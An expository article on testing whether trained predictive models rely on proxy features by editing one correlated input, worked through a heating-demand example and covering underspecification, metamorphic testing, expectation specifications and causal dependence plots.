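# Testing whether a model relies on proxy features by changing one correlated input

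## What the test asks, with a small example

A predictive model takes facts about a case, such as a house, a river basin or a loan applicant, and estimates something not yet known about it. Training fits the model to past cases, and the model can use any input that improves its estimates, even one that doesn't help cause the outcome. For example, latitude predicts heating bills largely because northern places are cold, and postcodes predict loan defaults partly because of who lives in them. Such inputs are called proxy features. They predict the outcome, or track a protected attribute such as race, because they are correlated with something else that the model is not given or does not use.

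A what-if test checks whether a trained model depends on a proxy feature. The tester copies one case, edits one input in the copy, runs the same model on both versions and compares the outputs. The edited input is typically one that moved together with the proxy in the training data (the correlated input). The two rarely changed separately in that data, but the edit can change one without the other.

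### Three models that fit the same data

After training, a model of this kind is a fixed function f of its inputs, so the same inputs always give the same output. Suppose an energy supplier wants to predict a house's daily heating demand, in kilowatt-hours, from the outdoor temperature t and the latitude l, both in degrees. In every training row, t = 50 − l, so the temperature is always 0 degrees at latitude 50 and 10 degrees at latitude 40. Temperature and latitude then carry the same information, and different functions fit the data equally well. Model A is 60 − 3t, which depends only on temperature, Model B is 3l − 90, which depends only on latitude, and Model C is their average, 1.5l − 1.5t − 15.

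Substituting 50 − l for t turns A into B, so all three agree on every training row. They would also agree on any held-out rows from the same source, which people normally use to check accuracy. The test then raises t by 5 degrees for the house at latitude 50 and keeps l the same.

| Model | Formula | l = 50, t = 0 | l = 50, t = 5 | l = 51, t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 − 3t | 60 | 45 | 60 |
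| B | 3l − 90 | 60 | 60 | 63 |
| C | 1.5l − 1.5t − 15 | 60 | 52.5 | 61.5 |

The edit distinguishes models that accuracy could not. All the training data lie on one line, and the warmed house lies off it. This is why the models give different answers for that house, and also why the training data can't show which of the three answers is right.

Many models besides these three fit the training rows perfectly, because any blend wA + (1 − w)B does, even when w is below 0 or above 1. Setting w = −1 gives 3t + 6l − 240, which fits every training row but predicts that heating demand rises to 75 when the weather warms up. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, draw the same comparison with a system of linear equations that has more unknowns than independent equations. They call a training procedure underspecified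 if it could return many models with similar error on held-out data.

Which model the fit produces then depends on details unrelated to houses, such as the penalty on the coefficients. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* explains that ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients, gives each of k identical predictors 1/k of the weight. Latitude and sign-reversed temperature are identical here apart from a constant, so a lightly penalised ridge fit is very close to model C. The lasso penalises the sum of absolute coefficients, which is 3 for each of A, B and C. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the lasso tends to pick a few features from a correlated group. On real data, where correlations are weaker, this would push the fit towards something like A or B.

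Larger models can also be equally accurate yet behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues retrained deep-learning systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Held-out accuracy stayed about the same, but behaviour on specially designed inputs varied between copies. Statisticians call the general phenomenon, in which several distinct models describe one dataset equally well, the Rashomon effect. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) credits the name to Breiman in 2001. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats it as already established that equally accurate gene-expression models differ in which genes they identify as important. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) held a network's internal representation fixed and replaced only the final classifier.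 Accuracy barely changed, but the edits needed to change a prediction were different. A what-if result therefore applies to one trained model, and the test has to be run again after retraining, even on the same data.

Sometimes the proxy predicts the label better than the real driver does. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier, reported by Winkler and colleagues in 2019, that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, in which case the most accurate model on that data would have to use the ink. The ink would be missing in ordinary use, before a doctor has looked at the lesion. Held-out accuracy does not show that a model relies on a proxy, whether the proxy predicts as well as the real driver or better.

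### Reliance, and the response to the edit

Reliance is how much the model's output changes when the proxy's value changes and the other inputs stay fixed. A one-degree change in latitude changes model A's output by 0, model B's by 3 and model C's by 1.5, as the last column of the table shows. This is close to the definition of influence in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), where an input is influential if changing it alone can change the output.

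The heating example also shows why changing temperature reveals something about a model's reliance on latitude. For a linear model to fit the training rows, its fall in demand per degree of warming and its reliance on a degree of latitude must add up to 3. If the response to temperature is less than 3, reliance on latitude makes up the difference. No such simple sum holds for models with dozens of inputs and curved responses, so testers track the prediction and the reliance separately. Reliance may also change when the correlated input moves, which is called a reliance shift. Models A, B and C cannot show one because their coefficients are constants.

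A response is domain-consistent if its direction, and where possible its size, agrees with what people know about the subject. Warmer air should lower heating demand, so models A and C pass the test of direction and B fails. Choosing between A and C requires outside knowledge of how much demand changes per degree.

Comparing predictions for warm and cold houses would not reveal these differences between the models. Training rows with t = 5 have l = 45, and every model predicts 45 for them. B's predictions fall by 3 per degree, as A's do, even though B's formula doesn't include temperature. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) uses the notation of causal modelling to distinguish conditioning on an input's value, which also brings in information about every correlated input, from intervening on the input, which breaks those links.

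Tschantz also distinguishes two meanings of "proxy", capacity and proxy use. Capacity is an association in the data, as in "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending". Proxy use is something the model does, as in "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". Capacity is so common that Tschantz warns of auditors going "proxy fishing". Latitude has perfect capacity to stand in for temperature in all three heating models, but only B and C use it.

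A tester can also edit the suspected proxy directly. *Quantizing Space and Time* (2025) describes a model that generates temperature series from satellite images and might have been using the image's location as a shortcut. Its developers replaced true locations with false ones and found no systematic change in average error. This is decent evidence against the shortcut, but average error can stay level while individual outputs change in offsetting directions.

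### What the model uses and what causes the outcome

Whether a model depends on latitude is a separate question from whether latitude drives heating demand. In the heating example, the answers can differ for either input. Temperature drives demand, but model B does not respond to it. Latitude also affects demand, because moving a house ten degrees south would put it in warmer air and reduce its heating. Model A does not rely on latitude, but this is not a defect, because temperature already accounts for latitude's whole effect.

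*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) uses small examples to compare an input's causal effect with its score from SHAP, a popular attribution method that gives each input a number for its share in a prediction. The causal effect is how much the average outcome would differ if someone set the input to a high value rather than a low one. In a chain where one input affects the outcome only through a second, the first gets a low SHAP score but has a large causal effect, as latitude does in the heating example. An input that the outcome itself causes gets a high score but has no causal effect. For example, a gas-meter reading predicts heating demand very well, but winding the meter back would not save any gas.

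Attribution methods differ in what they measure. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on data from a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but leaving out body mass index. One version of SHAP gave body mass index no credit, since the model never received it. The other version, which follows the correlations in the data, gave it some. Chen and colleagues call the first version "true to the model" and defend its use by a bank explaining its own loan model. They call the second "true to the data" and defend its use by a biologist looking for genes worth testing. A what-if test that edits one input and holds the rest fixed is also true to the model.

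This question is also easier to answer. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, observe that one can simply change a computer system's input and see how the output changes, whereas such experiments are seldom possible in nature. They add that the result does not necessarily reveal causes outside the system. Model B's flat response is therefore evidence about model B, not necessarily about the world outside it.

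### From job applications to the What-If Tool

Social scientists used this kind of test on people long before anyone used it on models. *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place* (Riach and Rich, 2002) traces the method to Britain, where Daniel's 1968 study sent matched pairs of actors to seek housing and jobs. In 1969, Jowell and Prescott-Clarke replaced the actors with written applications that matched on qualifications and experience but differed in the applicant's ethnic origin.

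The best-known American version is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and assigned the names at random. Applicants with white-sounding names needed about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with African-American-sounding names needed about 15. Bertrand and Mullainathan also randomised the postal addresses, and an address in a wealthier neighbourhood raised the callback rate. Because a first name may also be a proxy for social class, they compared the callback rate for each name with the education of mothers who had given their children that name, and found little relationship.

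An employer would notice the same letter sent twice under two names, so the letters in a pair have to differ in wording and layout. Researchers average over many pairs to cancel out those differences. With a fixed model, a tester can submit an exact copy of an input with one number changed, as often as they like. D'Amour and colleagues call tests on such matched sets of inputs contrastive evaluations.

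*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's graphical interface for this procedure, in which users select a case, edit a value and rerun the model. An earlier program, Prospector, already let users do much the same. The What-If Tool also plots how the prediction changes as one input varies across its range (a partial dependence plot). One of its first users, a researcher with a model already in production, found that this plot was completely flat for an input that should have mattered, because a bug kept the input from reaching the model. From the outside, this bug looks just like model B's lack of response to temperature, so a flat response is a reason to check that the input reaches the model before concluding that the model relies on a proxy.

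### The search that runs the other way

The What-If Tool can also be used to answer what Wexler and colleagues call an inverse question: what would have to be different for this person to get the loan? The answer is a counterfactual explanation, which ideally changes as little as possible. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, treat a counterfactual as an if-then statement and note that this kind of explanation searches for the "if". In a what-if test, we choose the change to the input (the "if") in advance and observe the model's output (the "then").

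Suppose the energy supplier adds a surcharge whenever predicted demand exceeds 51. For the house at latitude 50, the smallest edit that removes the surcharge is 3 degrees of warming under model A and a move 3 degrees south under model B. Under model C, it is both changes together, if size is measured by the sum of squared changes. Searching for the smallest edit reveals B's dependence on latitude, but it selects a different edit for each model, so the results don't show how the models respond to the same change. The surcharge decision also reveals less than the predicted demand. Warming by 5 degrees lowers C's prediction from 60 to 52.5, but the surcharge stays, as it does under B, so the decision alone doesn't show that C responds to temperature.

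The two procedures can seem to contradict each other. In a census example, Wexler and colleagues took a person with capital gains of $3,411 whom a neural network had placed in the low-income class. Raising the gains to $20,000 increased the high-income score from 0.336 to 0.991, yet the most similar person in the high-income class had capital gains of zero. Both results were correct because the network had learned to associate small gains with low incomes and large gains with high ones. It did not associate zero, the value in 90 percent of the rows, with either class in particular.

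### When a proxy carries real information

Finding that a model uses a proxy does not show that it should stop. On lending, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst on criteria that are "genuinely relevant" to a decision but also reveal membership of a protected class. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, gives the example of the length of a credit history, which helps in judging a borrower but also reveals the borrower's age. Sharma cites a US Federal Reserve definition under which a feature is a proxy only if all of its predictive power comes from its association with the group. Length of credit history would probably not count as a proxy under that definition. Sharma thinks the definition depends too much on the outcome being predicted, and prefers to measure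 how strongly any range of a feature's values points to one group, then adjust the feature in a way that keeps some of its legitimate signal.

Latitude also carries legitimate information about heating demand, because winter days are shorter further north and less sun comes through the windows. Suppose the true rule for heating demand is 0.5l − 2.5t + 35, where the latitude term stands for daylight. This rule also matches every training row, and it gives 47.5 for the warmed house. Model A, which doesn't use latitude, gives 45, so it overestimates how much a warm spell reduces demand.

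## Writing down the expected response before the test

In the heating example, warming the house at latitude 50 by 5 degrees lowered model C's prediction from 60 to 52.5. Judging that result requires knowing how far the prediction should have fallen. A tester who knows only that warmth reduces heating would conclude that C did well. But if the true rule is the one with the daylight term, demand should have fallen to 47.5, and C predicted only 60 percent of the drop.

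Changed decisions about people are just as hard to interpret. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) points out that when an edit to a patient's neighbourhood changes a model's answer, the model may have responded correctly to information about health or incorrectly to a label. Someone has to state which response is correct, preferably before the run, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason why a result of 52.5 was about right.

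*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how much late choices matter. With the same dataset and model specification, predictions of whether a social media post would get at least 10 reposts were close to 100 percent accurate, but predictions of the number of reposts explained only about 35 percent of the variation. A researcher who tried both might publish the first result and discard the second. Hofman and colleagues therefore want researchers to write down their plans before training and again before they touch the test data. What-if tests leave similar choices open, including which cases to test, how much to change the input and what tolerance to use.

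### Four kinds of expectation

Some expectations require more knowledge of the subject from the tester than others. The table shows four expectations applied to the house at latitude 50.

| Expectation | Change in temperature | Response due | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 25 to 30 | none | falls by 15: fail | no change: pass | falls by 7.5: fail |
| Direction | 0 to 5 | a fall | falls by 15: pass | no change: fail | falls by 7.5: pass |
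| Bound on size | 0 to 5 | a fall of 12 to 15.6 | pass | fail | fail |
| Reference value | 0 to 5 | a fall of 12.5, give or take 1 | fail | fail | fail |

A house needs no heating at 25 degrees, so raising the outdoor temperature to 30 should not change the predicted heating. Only model B passes this test, but it wrongly predicts 60 kilowatt-hours of heating at both temperatures. Any model that ignores an input will pass every no-change test on that input.

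For the bound, suppose houses of this type lose 100 to 130 watts for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. Over 24 hours, that is 2.4 to 3.12 kilowatt-hours per degree, or 12 to 15.6 kilowatt-hours for 5 degrees. The reference value comes from the rule that includes the daylight term.

*Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) defines a decreasing relation as f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε, where x′ is the edited case and ε is a small tolerance. This rules out a rise larger than ε but doesn't require a fall, so model B would pass even though its output stays at 60. A test meant to catch models that use latitude in place of temperature has to require a fall larger than ε.

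### Checking relations instead of answers

Programmers usually test software by comparing its output with the correct answer. Often nobody knows the correct answer, which software engineers call the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, avoids this problem by running the program on related inputs and checking whether the outputs are related as expected. For example, someone who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 can still check that a program returns the same value for 1.234 and for π − 1.234. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example for language models, in which replacing a word with a synonym should not change the predicted sentiment.

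In *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application*, Hiremath, Claus and colleagues (2020) write such a relation as f(g(X)) = h(f(X)), where g is the edit to the input and h is the expected change in the output. In the heating case, g adds 5 degrees and h subtracts 12.5. Their example calculates the kinetic energy of the ocean surface on a map whose edges join up, so sliding the map sideways should leave the energy unchanged.

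*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language models with a method called CheckList. An invariance test makes an edit that should not affect the prediction, such as changing Cuba to Canada in a tweet to an airline. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8 percent of these location swaps. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the prediction one way. For example, adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not make a tweet's sentiment more positive, and a rise of more than 0.1 counts as a failure. Google's model failed 34.6 percent of these tests.

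CheckList also shows that the expected response to the same kind of edit can differ between tasks. Swapping one location for another should not change the predicted sentiment. But if the task is to say whether two questions are duplicates, changing England to Turkey in only one of them should make the answer "no".

### Violations that are not faults

A relation can also be wrong. In *Bug or not Bug?*, Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023) tested a program that adds two numbers between 0 and 9. They expected that multiplying both numbers by a constant greater than 1 would increase the sum. It did in 99 percent of cases. In the rest, both numbers were zero, so the program was correct and the relation needed an exception.

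The exceptions are harder to spot with clinical models. Wu, E and Chen tested five relations on three models of heart disease, using a dataset of 303 patients. One relation was that changing a patient's sex should leave the prediction unchanged, and the models violated it for 28 to 87 percent of the 61 test patients. However, heart disease is more common in men at most ages, so a model that responds to sex may well be right. Another relation was that a larger ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical trace, should not lower the predicted risk. All three models violated it for at least 77 percent of patients. They may have learned the wrong direction, but reversed outcome labels would produce the same result. Wu and colleagues plan to have intensive-care doctors review their relations and to check each direction against patient data. They had done neither for these five, so we can't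 tell how many of the violations are faults.

In *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this screening before testing. They test surrogates, neural networks that imitate slow physical simulations, here of a fluid flowing past a cylinder. They use a relation as a test only if it meets four conditions.

1. **It has a basis in the domain.** A physical law or a fact about the software has to justify the relation. In a fluid of constant density, as much must flow into any small region as flows out. Li and colleagues rejected this relation for a second model, of air flowing over a wing section, because the air's density varied by a factor of about 2.25. A model that violated the relation there would have been behaving correctly.
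2. **Its preconditions hold.** The tester lists what the edit changes and what has to stay the same. In the heating test, the house must still need heating on the warmer day, and its insulation and thermostat setting must not change.
3. **The outputs remain comparable.** If the tester reflects the fluid top to bottom, the vertical velocities have to change sign before the comparison, and the inlet must still be an inlet. Similarly, if the energy supplier's model predicted all electricity use, warming a summer day could raise its output through air conditioning, and "warmer means less" would no longer apply.
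4. **The tolerance exceeds the measurement's own error.** Li and colleagues' tool for measuring net flow out of small regions gave clearly non-zero values even for the reference simulation, so they postponed that test. If the supplier's system rounded each prediction to the nearest 10 kilowatt-hours, the difference between two predictions could be wrong by as much as 10, and a tolerance of 1 would be useless.

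A relation that holds only approximately can still serve as a stress test, but its failures are weaker evidence.

The verdict can be pass, fail, skipped because a precondition was missing, outside the relation's domain, within numerical error, or inconclusive. Li and colleagues rate each result by how badly the model violated the relation and how far the edited case lies outside the conditions in which the relation holds. They blame the model only when the violation is large and the case lies within those conditions.

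Recording skips separately from passes prevents a test that skipped every case from being mistaken for a pass. Wu and colleagues reversed the sign of every blood pressure in their data and retrained the models. Their filter for impossible values then excluded all 61 test patients, so the violation rate for blood pressure fell from 31–67 percent to zero. They explain that this zero does not mean the models passed, because no patients were left to test.

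### An accurate model that broke a mirror symmetry

Li and colleagues' cylinder surrogate predicted the next time step accurately, with a median error of 0.0216 relative to the size of the true flow. They then reflected the flow top to bottom, ran the model again and compared the new prediction with the reflection of the old one. The median difference was 0.737, about 34 times the prediction error, and the model failed this test on all ten time steps they tried.

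They report this as a stress finding, not as a failure of an exact symmetry. The cylinder was 7.2 millimetres off centre, and some reflected grid points were off from the nearest real point by about the distance between neighbouring points. The violation was about four times the error expected from this mismatch alone, but the model might have amplified the mismatch. The factor of 34 is also rough because it compares two different quantities.

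Li and colleagues then built a perfectly symmetric grid, where the exact relation did apply. The surrogate failed there too, with a difference of 1.10. This shows that the model had not learned the symmetry. The test doesn't measure how large the resulting errors are in ordinary use, because its grid, unlike the training data, had no cylinder.

### Where the reference comes from

The rubric requires a basis for each relation, and testers can draw on several kinds. A physical law is the most secure when it applies. *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues, 2021) compares two neural networks that predict room temperature. The conventional one had a lower training error than the one with physics built in, but it predicted higher temperatures with the cooling on than with the heating on. Testers can tell that this is wrong without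 any data. A law misleads when it does not hold in the case being tested, as with the air over the wing, or when the tolerance is so strict that even a perfect model would fail. To guard against the second problem, *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks its tests of river-flow models on reference models that obey the law exactly and on others that were deliberately broken.

In subjects without exact laws, expert judgement can supply the expected response. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) describes a model of bladder-cancer recurrence that predicted lower risk for worse cancer. Ranking checks, calibration checks and SHAP did not reveal the fault. The paper recommends testing whether the model's responses move in the direction clinicians expect, with those expectations set in advance, and estimates that this would take an afternoon.

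Experts may have a different outcome in mind from the one the model predicts. In a well-known case, a model gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) explains that these patients were more likely to go straight to intensive care, so they did survive more often under usual hospital care. The researchers wanted to know who would survive if sent home, and a doctor who expects asthma to raise the risk is thinking of that outcome. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) repairs a similar model by setting asthma's effect to zero, but acknowledges that one could argue for a positive effect. The expected response to adding asthma to a patient's record could therefore be a fall, no change or a rise in predicted risk, depending on what the prediction is for.

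Treatment can also change a relation that seems safe to assume. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* examines pneumonia deaths by the level of urea nitrogen in the blood. Without treatment, risk would probably rise smoothly with that level. The recorded risk instead jumps and sometimes falls as the level rises, which suggests that doctors treat patients differently at different levels. A model that describes these records correctly would fail a test that requires risk to rise with urea nitrogen.

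In a simulation, the tester knows the rule that determines the outcome. Wu and Xiao generated patients from their own rule, so they know exactly how much each field should matter. However, their results apply to simulated patients, and a true rule can imply a response that the model could not have learned from its training data, such as the 47.5 in the heating example.

Wu and Xiao's other reference, a simple regression fitted to the same examples that the language model receives, does not have this requirement. They call it "a specific learner, not a unique standard". With the heating data, for example, ridge regression would put the reference near 52.5, while the lasso could put it at 45 or 60. Both kinds of reference are still worth having where possible. If a model agrees with the regression but not with the true rule, it probably needs different data, whereas if it disagrees with both,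 the problem is in the model itself.

### When experts disagree about the proxy

Experts sometimes agree on the facts but disagree on whether a model should use a proxy. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, which estimate the risk of heart disease, leave out race but can include an index of neighbourhood deprivation based on zip codes. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* reports that the index followed years of debate. Britain's QRISK calculator has included area deprivation since 2007 and ethnicity since 2008.

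*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, by contrast, keeps race in its model, arguing that an area's average is a poor guide to an individual. In its data, 35.9 percent of Black patients and 20.7 percent of White patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. Removing race would lower the estimate for a typical Black patient by about 3 percentage points. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* finds no consensus on whether to include race. Critics fear racial profiling and the treatment of a social category as biology, while others fear that omitting race would make predictions less accurate and harm minority patients most.

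Suppose a tester raises a patient's deprivation index, leaves the clinical inputs alone and sees the predicted risk rise by 2 points. People will disagree about whether this is a failure, because some think the index should carry no weight and others think deprivation is a real risk. More testing can't resolve that. Considering what the prediction is for may help. *Predictably unequal* separates decisions in which one outcome is plainly better for the person, such as getting a loan or a donor organ, from decisions such as whether to take a statin, in which patients mainly want an accurate estimate. It describes the use of race and its proxies as much more objectionable in the first kind.

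If the disagreement remains, the tester can write down both expectations and report the result against each. Some results will be faults under both. If the index's predictive value justifies a rise of at most 3 points, both sides should object to a rise of 8 or to a fall. Only results between 0 and 3 remain in dispute.

### A specification for one test

Li and colleagues use a card to record each relation that passes their rubric. The card below adapts theirs to the heating model. In this hypothetical example, the supplier has measured heat loss in houses of this type and found that demand falls by 2.5 kilowatt-hours per degree, give or take 0.2.

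| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does predicted demand fall by the right amount when the day is warmer and the house stays where it is? |
| Model | The current version, with its parameters fixed. Repeat the test after any retraining. |
| Cases | 200 randomly chosen held-out houses with outdoor temperatures from −5 to 10 degrees |
| Edit | Add 5 degrees to the temperature. Leave latitude as it is. |
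| Basis | A house loses heat in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. |
| Preconditions | The house still needs heating after the edit. Insulation and thermostat setting stay the same. |
| Measure | Prediction before the edit minus prediction after it, in kilowatt-hours per day |
| Response due | A fall of 12.5 |
| Tolerance | 1 either way, from the uncertainty in measured heat loss (5 × 0.2). Predictions have one decimal place, so rounding adds at most 0.1. |
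| Exclusions | Houses with missing temperatures. Count them as skipped, not passed. |
| Check on the set-up | Confirm in the logs that the edited temperature reaches the model. |
| Data support | No training row combines these temperatures and latitudes. Report this with the result. |
| Pass | At least 95 percent of the tested houses show a fall between 11.5 and 13.5. |
| Inconclusive | The tester has to skip more than 20 percent of the houses. |
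| Meaning of a smaller fall | The model may rely on latitude more than daylight justifies, as B and C do. |
| Meaning of a larger fall | The model may rely on latitude too little, as A does. |
| What a failure cannot show | That latitude has no effect on heating demand |
| Sign-off | Name of the tester and date, entered before the first run |

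## Choosing what changes along with the perturbed input

The instructions on the heating model's card were to add 5 degrees to the temperature and leave latitude unchanged. Keeping latitude fixed was a choice. No house at latitude 50 had a 5-degree day in the training data, so a tester who wanted a realistic case could also have moved the house to latitude 45. All three models would then have predicted 45, and the test would not have distinguished them.

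When testers change one input, they can handle the others in five main ways. The table shows each way for a change in latitude, starting from the house at latitude 50 on a 0-degree day, for which all three models predict 60.

| What the tester does | Edited case | A | B | C | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes latitude alone | l = 52, t = 0 | 60 | 66 | 63 | Does the model use latitude itself? |
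| Draws the temperature from those found at the new latitude | l = 52, t = −2 | 66 | 66 | 66 | What does the model predict for typical houses at latitude 52? |
| Updates whatever latitude causes | l = 52, t = −2 | 66 | 66 | 66 | What would the model predict if this house moved? |
| Swaps in another house's latitude | l = 40, t = 0 | 60 | 30 | 45 | Does the model use latitude, over the range that real houses cover? |
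| Looks for a real house at latitude 52 on a 0-degree day | none exists | – | – | – | Does the model treat similar real cases differently? |

The definition of reliance requires a single-input change, such as changing only latitude. If we also lower the temperature because latitude affects it, we are making a linked change.

When the tester edits latitude, drawing the temperature and updating it produce the same edited case, but the two methods produce different cases when the tester edits temperature. All training houses with 5-degree days are at latitude 45, so drawing the latitude moves the house there. Updating only what temperature causes leaves the house at latitude 50, because temperature doesn't affect where a house is. The warming test on the card therefore changes only one input and still describes something that could happen to this house. Changing latitude alone is harder to interpret.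 A 0-degree day at latitude 52 is possible, but it isn't what the house would get by moving north, so it is harder to say what the prediction should be.

### Individual curves and their average

Repeating a single-input change over a range of values gives a curve for each case. If case i has inputs xᵢ₁ to xᵢₚ, its individual conditional expectation curve for input j is

ICEᵢⱼ(x) = f(xᵢ₁, …, x, …, xᵢₚ),

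where x replaces the case's own value of input j and everything else stays the same. The partial dependence function is the average of these curves over N cases:

PDⱼ(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ ICEᵢⱼ(x).

Suppose we vary the temperature t for three houses at latitudes 40, 45 and 50. Under model A, all three houses have the same curve, 60 − 3t. Under model B, the curves are flat lines at 30, 45 and 60, and their average is flat at 45. Under model C, the curves are parallel lines that fall by 1.5 per degree of temperature, and their average falls at the same rate.

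The average can also hide a fault. A fourth model, 60 − 3t + (t + l − 50)(l − 45), fits every training row too, because its last term is zero whenever t = 50 − l. One degree of warming lowers its prediction by 8 at latitude 40 and by 3 at latitude 45, but raises it by 2 at latitude 50. Its partial dependence falls by 3 per degree, as model A's does, so a tester who saw only the average would not notice that the model gets the direction wrong for the northern house.

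### Letting the other inputs follow

*Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) uses an explicit causal assumption to decide how the other inputs change. The tester supplies a small causal model of how the inputs affect one another, which can leave out the outcome. For each new value of the edited input, the causal model calculates the other inputs, and the predictive model then runs on the full set.

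For the heating data, the causal model could be t = 50 − l + e, where e is how much warmer the day is than usual for that latitude. Each case keeps its own e when its latitude is changed. If the house at latitude 50 is 3 degrees warmer than usual that day, moving it to latitude 52 gives it a temperature of 1 degree rather than the usual −2.

Loftus and colleagues define several plots, which differ in what they allow to follow the edit:

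- **Total dependence:** every input that the edited one affects takes its new value.
- **Natural direct dependence:** the other inputs keep the values they had in the data.
- **Natural indirect dependence:** the edited input returns to its original value, but the inputs it affects keep the values that the edit gave them.
- **Partially controlled dependence:** the tester fixes some inputs at chosen constants and lets the rest follow.

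One degree of latitude has a total effect of 3 on the predictions of models A, B and C. The direct effect is 0 for A, 3 for B and 1.5 for C, and the rest is indirect, through temperature. Loftus and colleagues prove that the natural direct dependence plot is identical to the partial dependence plot, so partial dependence shows only the part of the effect that does not pass through other inputs.

The main example from Loftus and colleagues has the same structure as a proxy problem. Parental income P raises school funding F, which equals 2P³ plus noise, and a graduate's starting salary is F − P² plus noise. With funding fixed, a higher parental income lowers the salary. When funding changes along with income, the salary varies as 2P³ − P², which dips slightly and then climbs steeply. Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict salary from income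 and funding. With funding fixed, the forest's predicted salary rose with income, whereas the true salary falls. The forest had apparently attributed some of funding's effect to income, which is closely correlated with funding.

Loftus and colleagues also fitted a linear model, and its total dependence on income was curved. A linear model can't produce a curve by itself, so the curve came from the assumed link between income and funding. The result of a linked change therefore depends partly on the tester's assumptions, and the plot can mislead if those are wrong. Loftus and colleagues suggest running the test under each plausible causal model and showing the range of results. In data on breast tumours, for example, an algorithm for inferring causal structure could not determine whether cell size affects cell shape or the reverse, so they compared the alternatives.

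Sometimes changing a single input makes no sense. Loftus and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a country's population, GDP and GDP per person. None of these can change while the other two stay fixed, because any two determine the third.

### Why realistic edits can fail to separate models

If the house moves to latitude 52 and the temperature falls to −2, the house stays on the line t = 50 − l. Models A, B and C and the rule with the daylight term all agree on that line, so all four give 66. An edit can separate the models only if it moves the house off the line, which also takes it outside the training data.

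Suppose real temperatures differ from the average for their latitude by e degrees, and the rule with the daylight term is true. Model A's predictions are then wrong by 0.5e kilowatt-hours, model B's by 2.5e and model C's by e. If e is typically about 4 degrees, B is wrong by about 10 kilowatt-hours, which an ordinary accuracy check would reveal, and a 5-degree warming is well within normal weather. If e is typically about 0.4 degrees, B is wrong by only about 1 kilowatt-hour, which other errors could easily hide, and a 5-degree warming is more than 12 times the usual variation. The edited cases are therefore furthest from the data when accuracy checks are least able to expose the proxy.

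A smaller edit partly avoids the problem. Warming the house by 0.4 degrees stays within the usual variation, and it lowers A's prediction by 1.2 and C's by 0.6 while leaving B's unchanged. Differences this small are visible unless the system rounds them away. But they do not show how a model would respond to a real warm spell, because its response may change at larger temperature increases.

### What models do where there are no data

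Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, studied what happens when testers break the correlations between inputs. They mainly criticize permutation importance, which a tester calculates by shuffling one column of the data, so that every case gets another case's value, and measuring how much the model's error grows. Partial dependence plots and individual curves also break these correlations. Hooker and Mentch point out that in a dataset that records sex and pregnancy, such methods evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

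If two inputs rise and fall together, the data lie along the diagonal of a square. Shuffling one input spreads the test cases over the whole square, including two corners with hardly any training cases nearby. The model has to extrapolate there, and its predictions depend largely on the type of model.

**Linear models** continue with the same slopes, however far the case is from the data.

**Decision trees** divide the input space into boxes and predict the average outcome of the training cases in each box. A box that covers an empty corner of that space must also include training cases from elsewhere, which may be unlike the edited case. In the heating data, a tree can separate cold northern days from warm southern ones by splitting on temperature or on latitude, and either split puts the training rows in the same boxes. For the house at latitude 50 warmed to 5 degrees, a finely divided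 tree that splits only on temperature predicts about 45, and one that splits only on latitude predicts about 60. A forest with equal numbers of the two would predict about 52.5, as does model C.

Neural networks become erratic away from their training data. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small networks on data with two correlated inputs, only one of which affected the outcome, predictions varied much more between networks in regions away from the data than near it.

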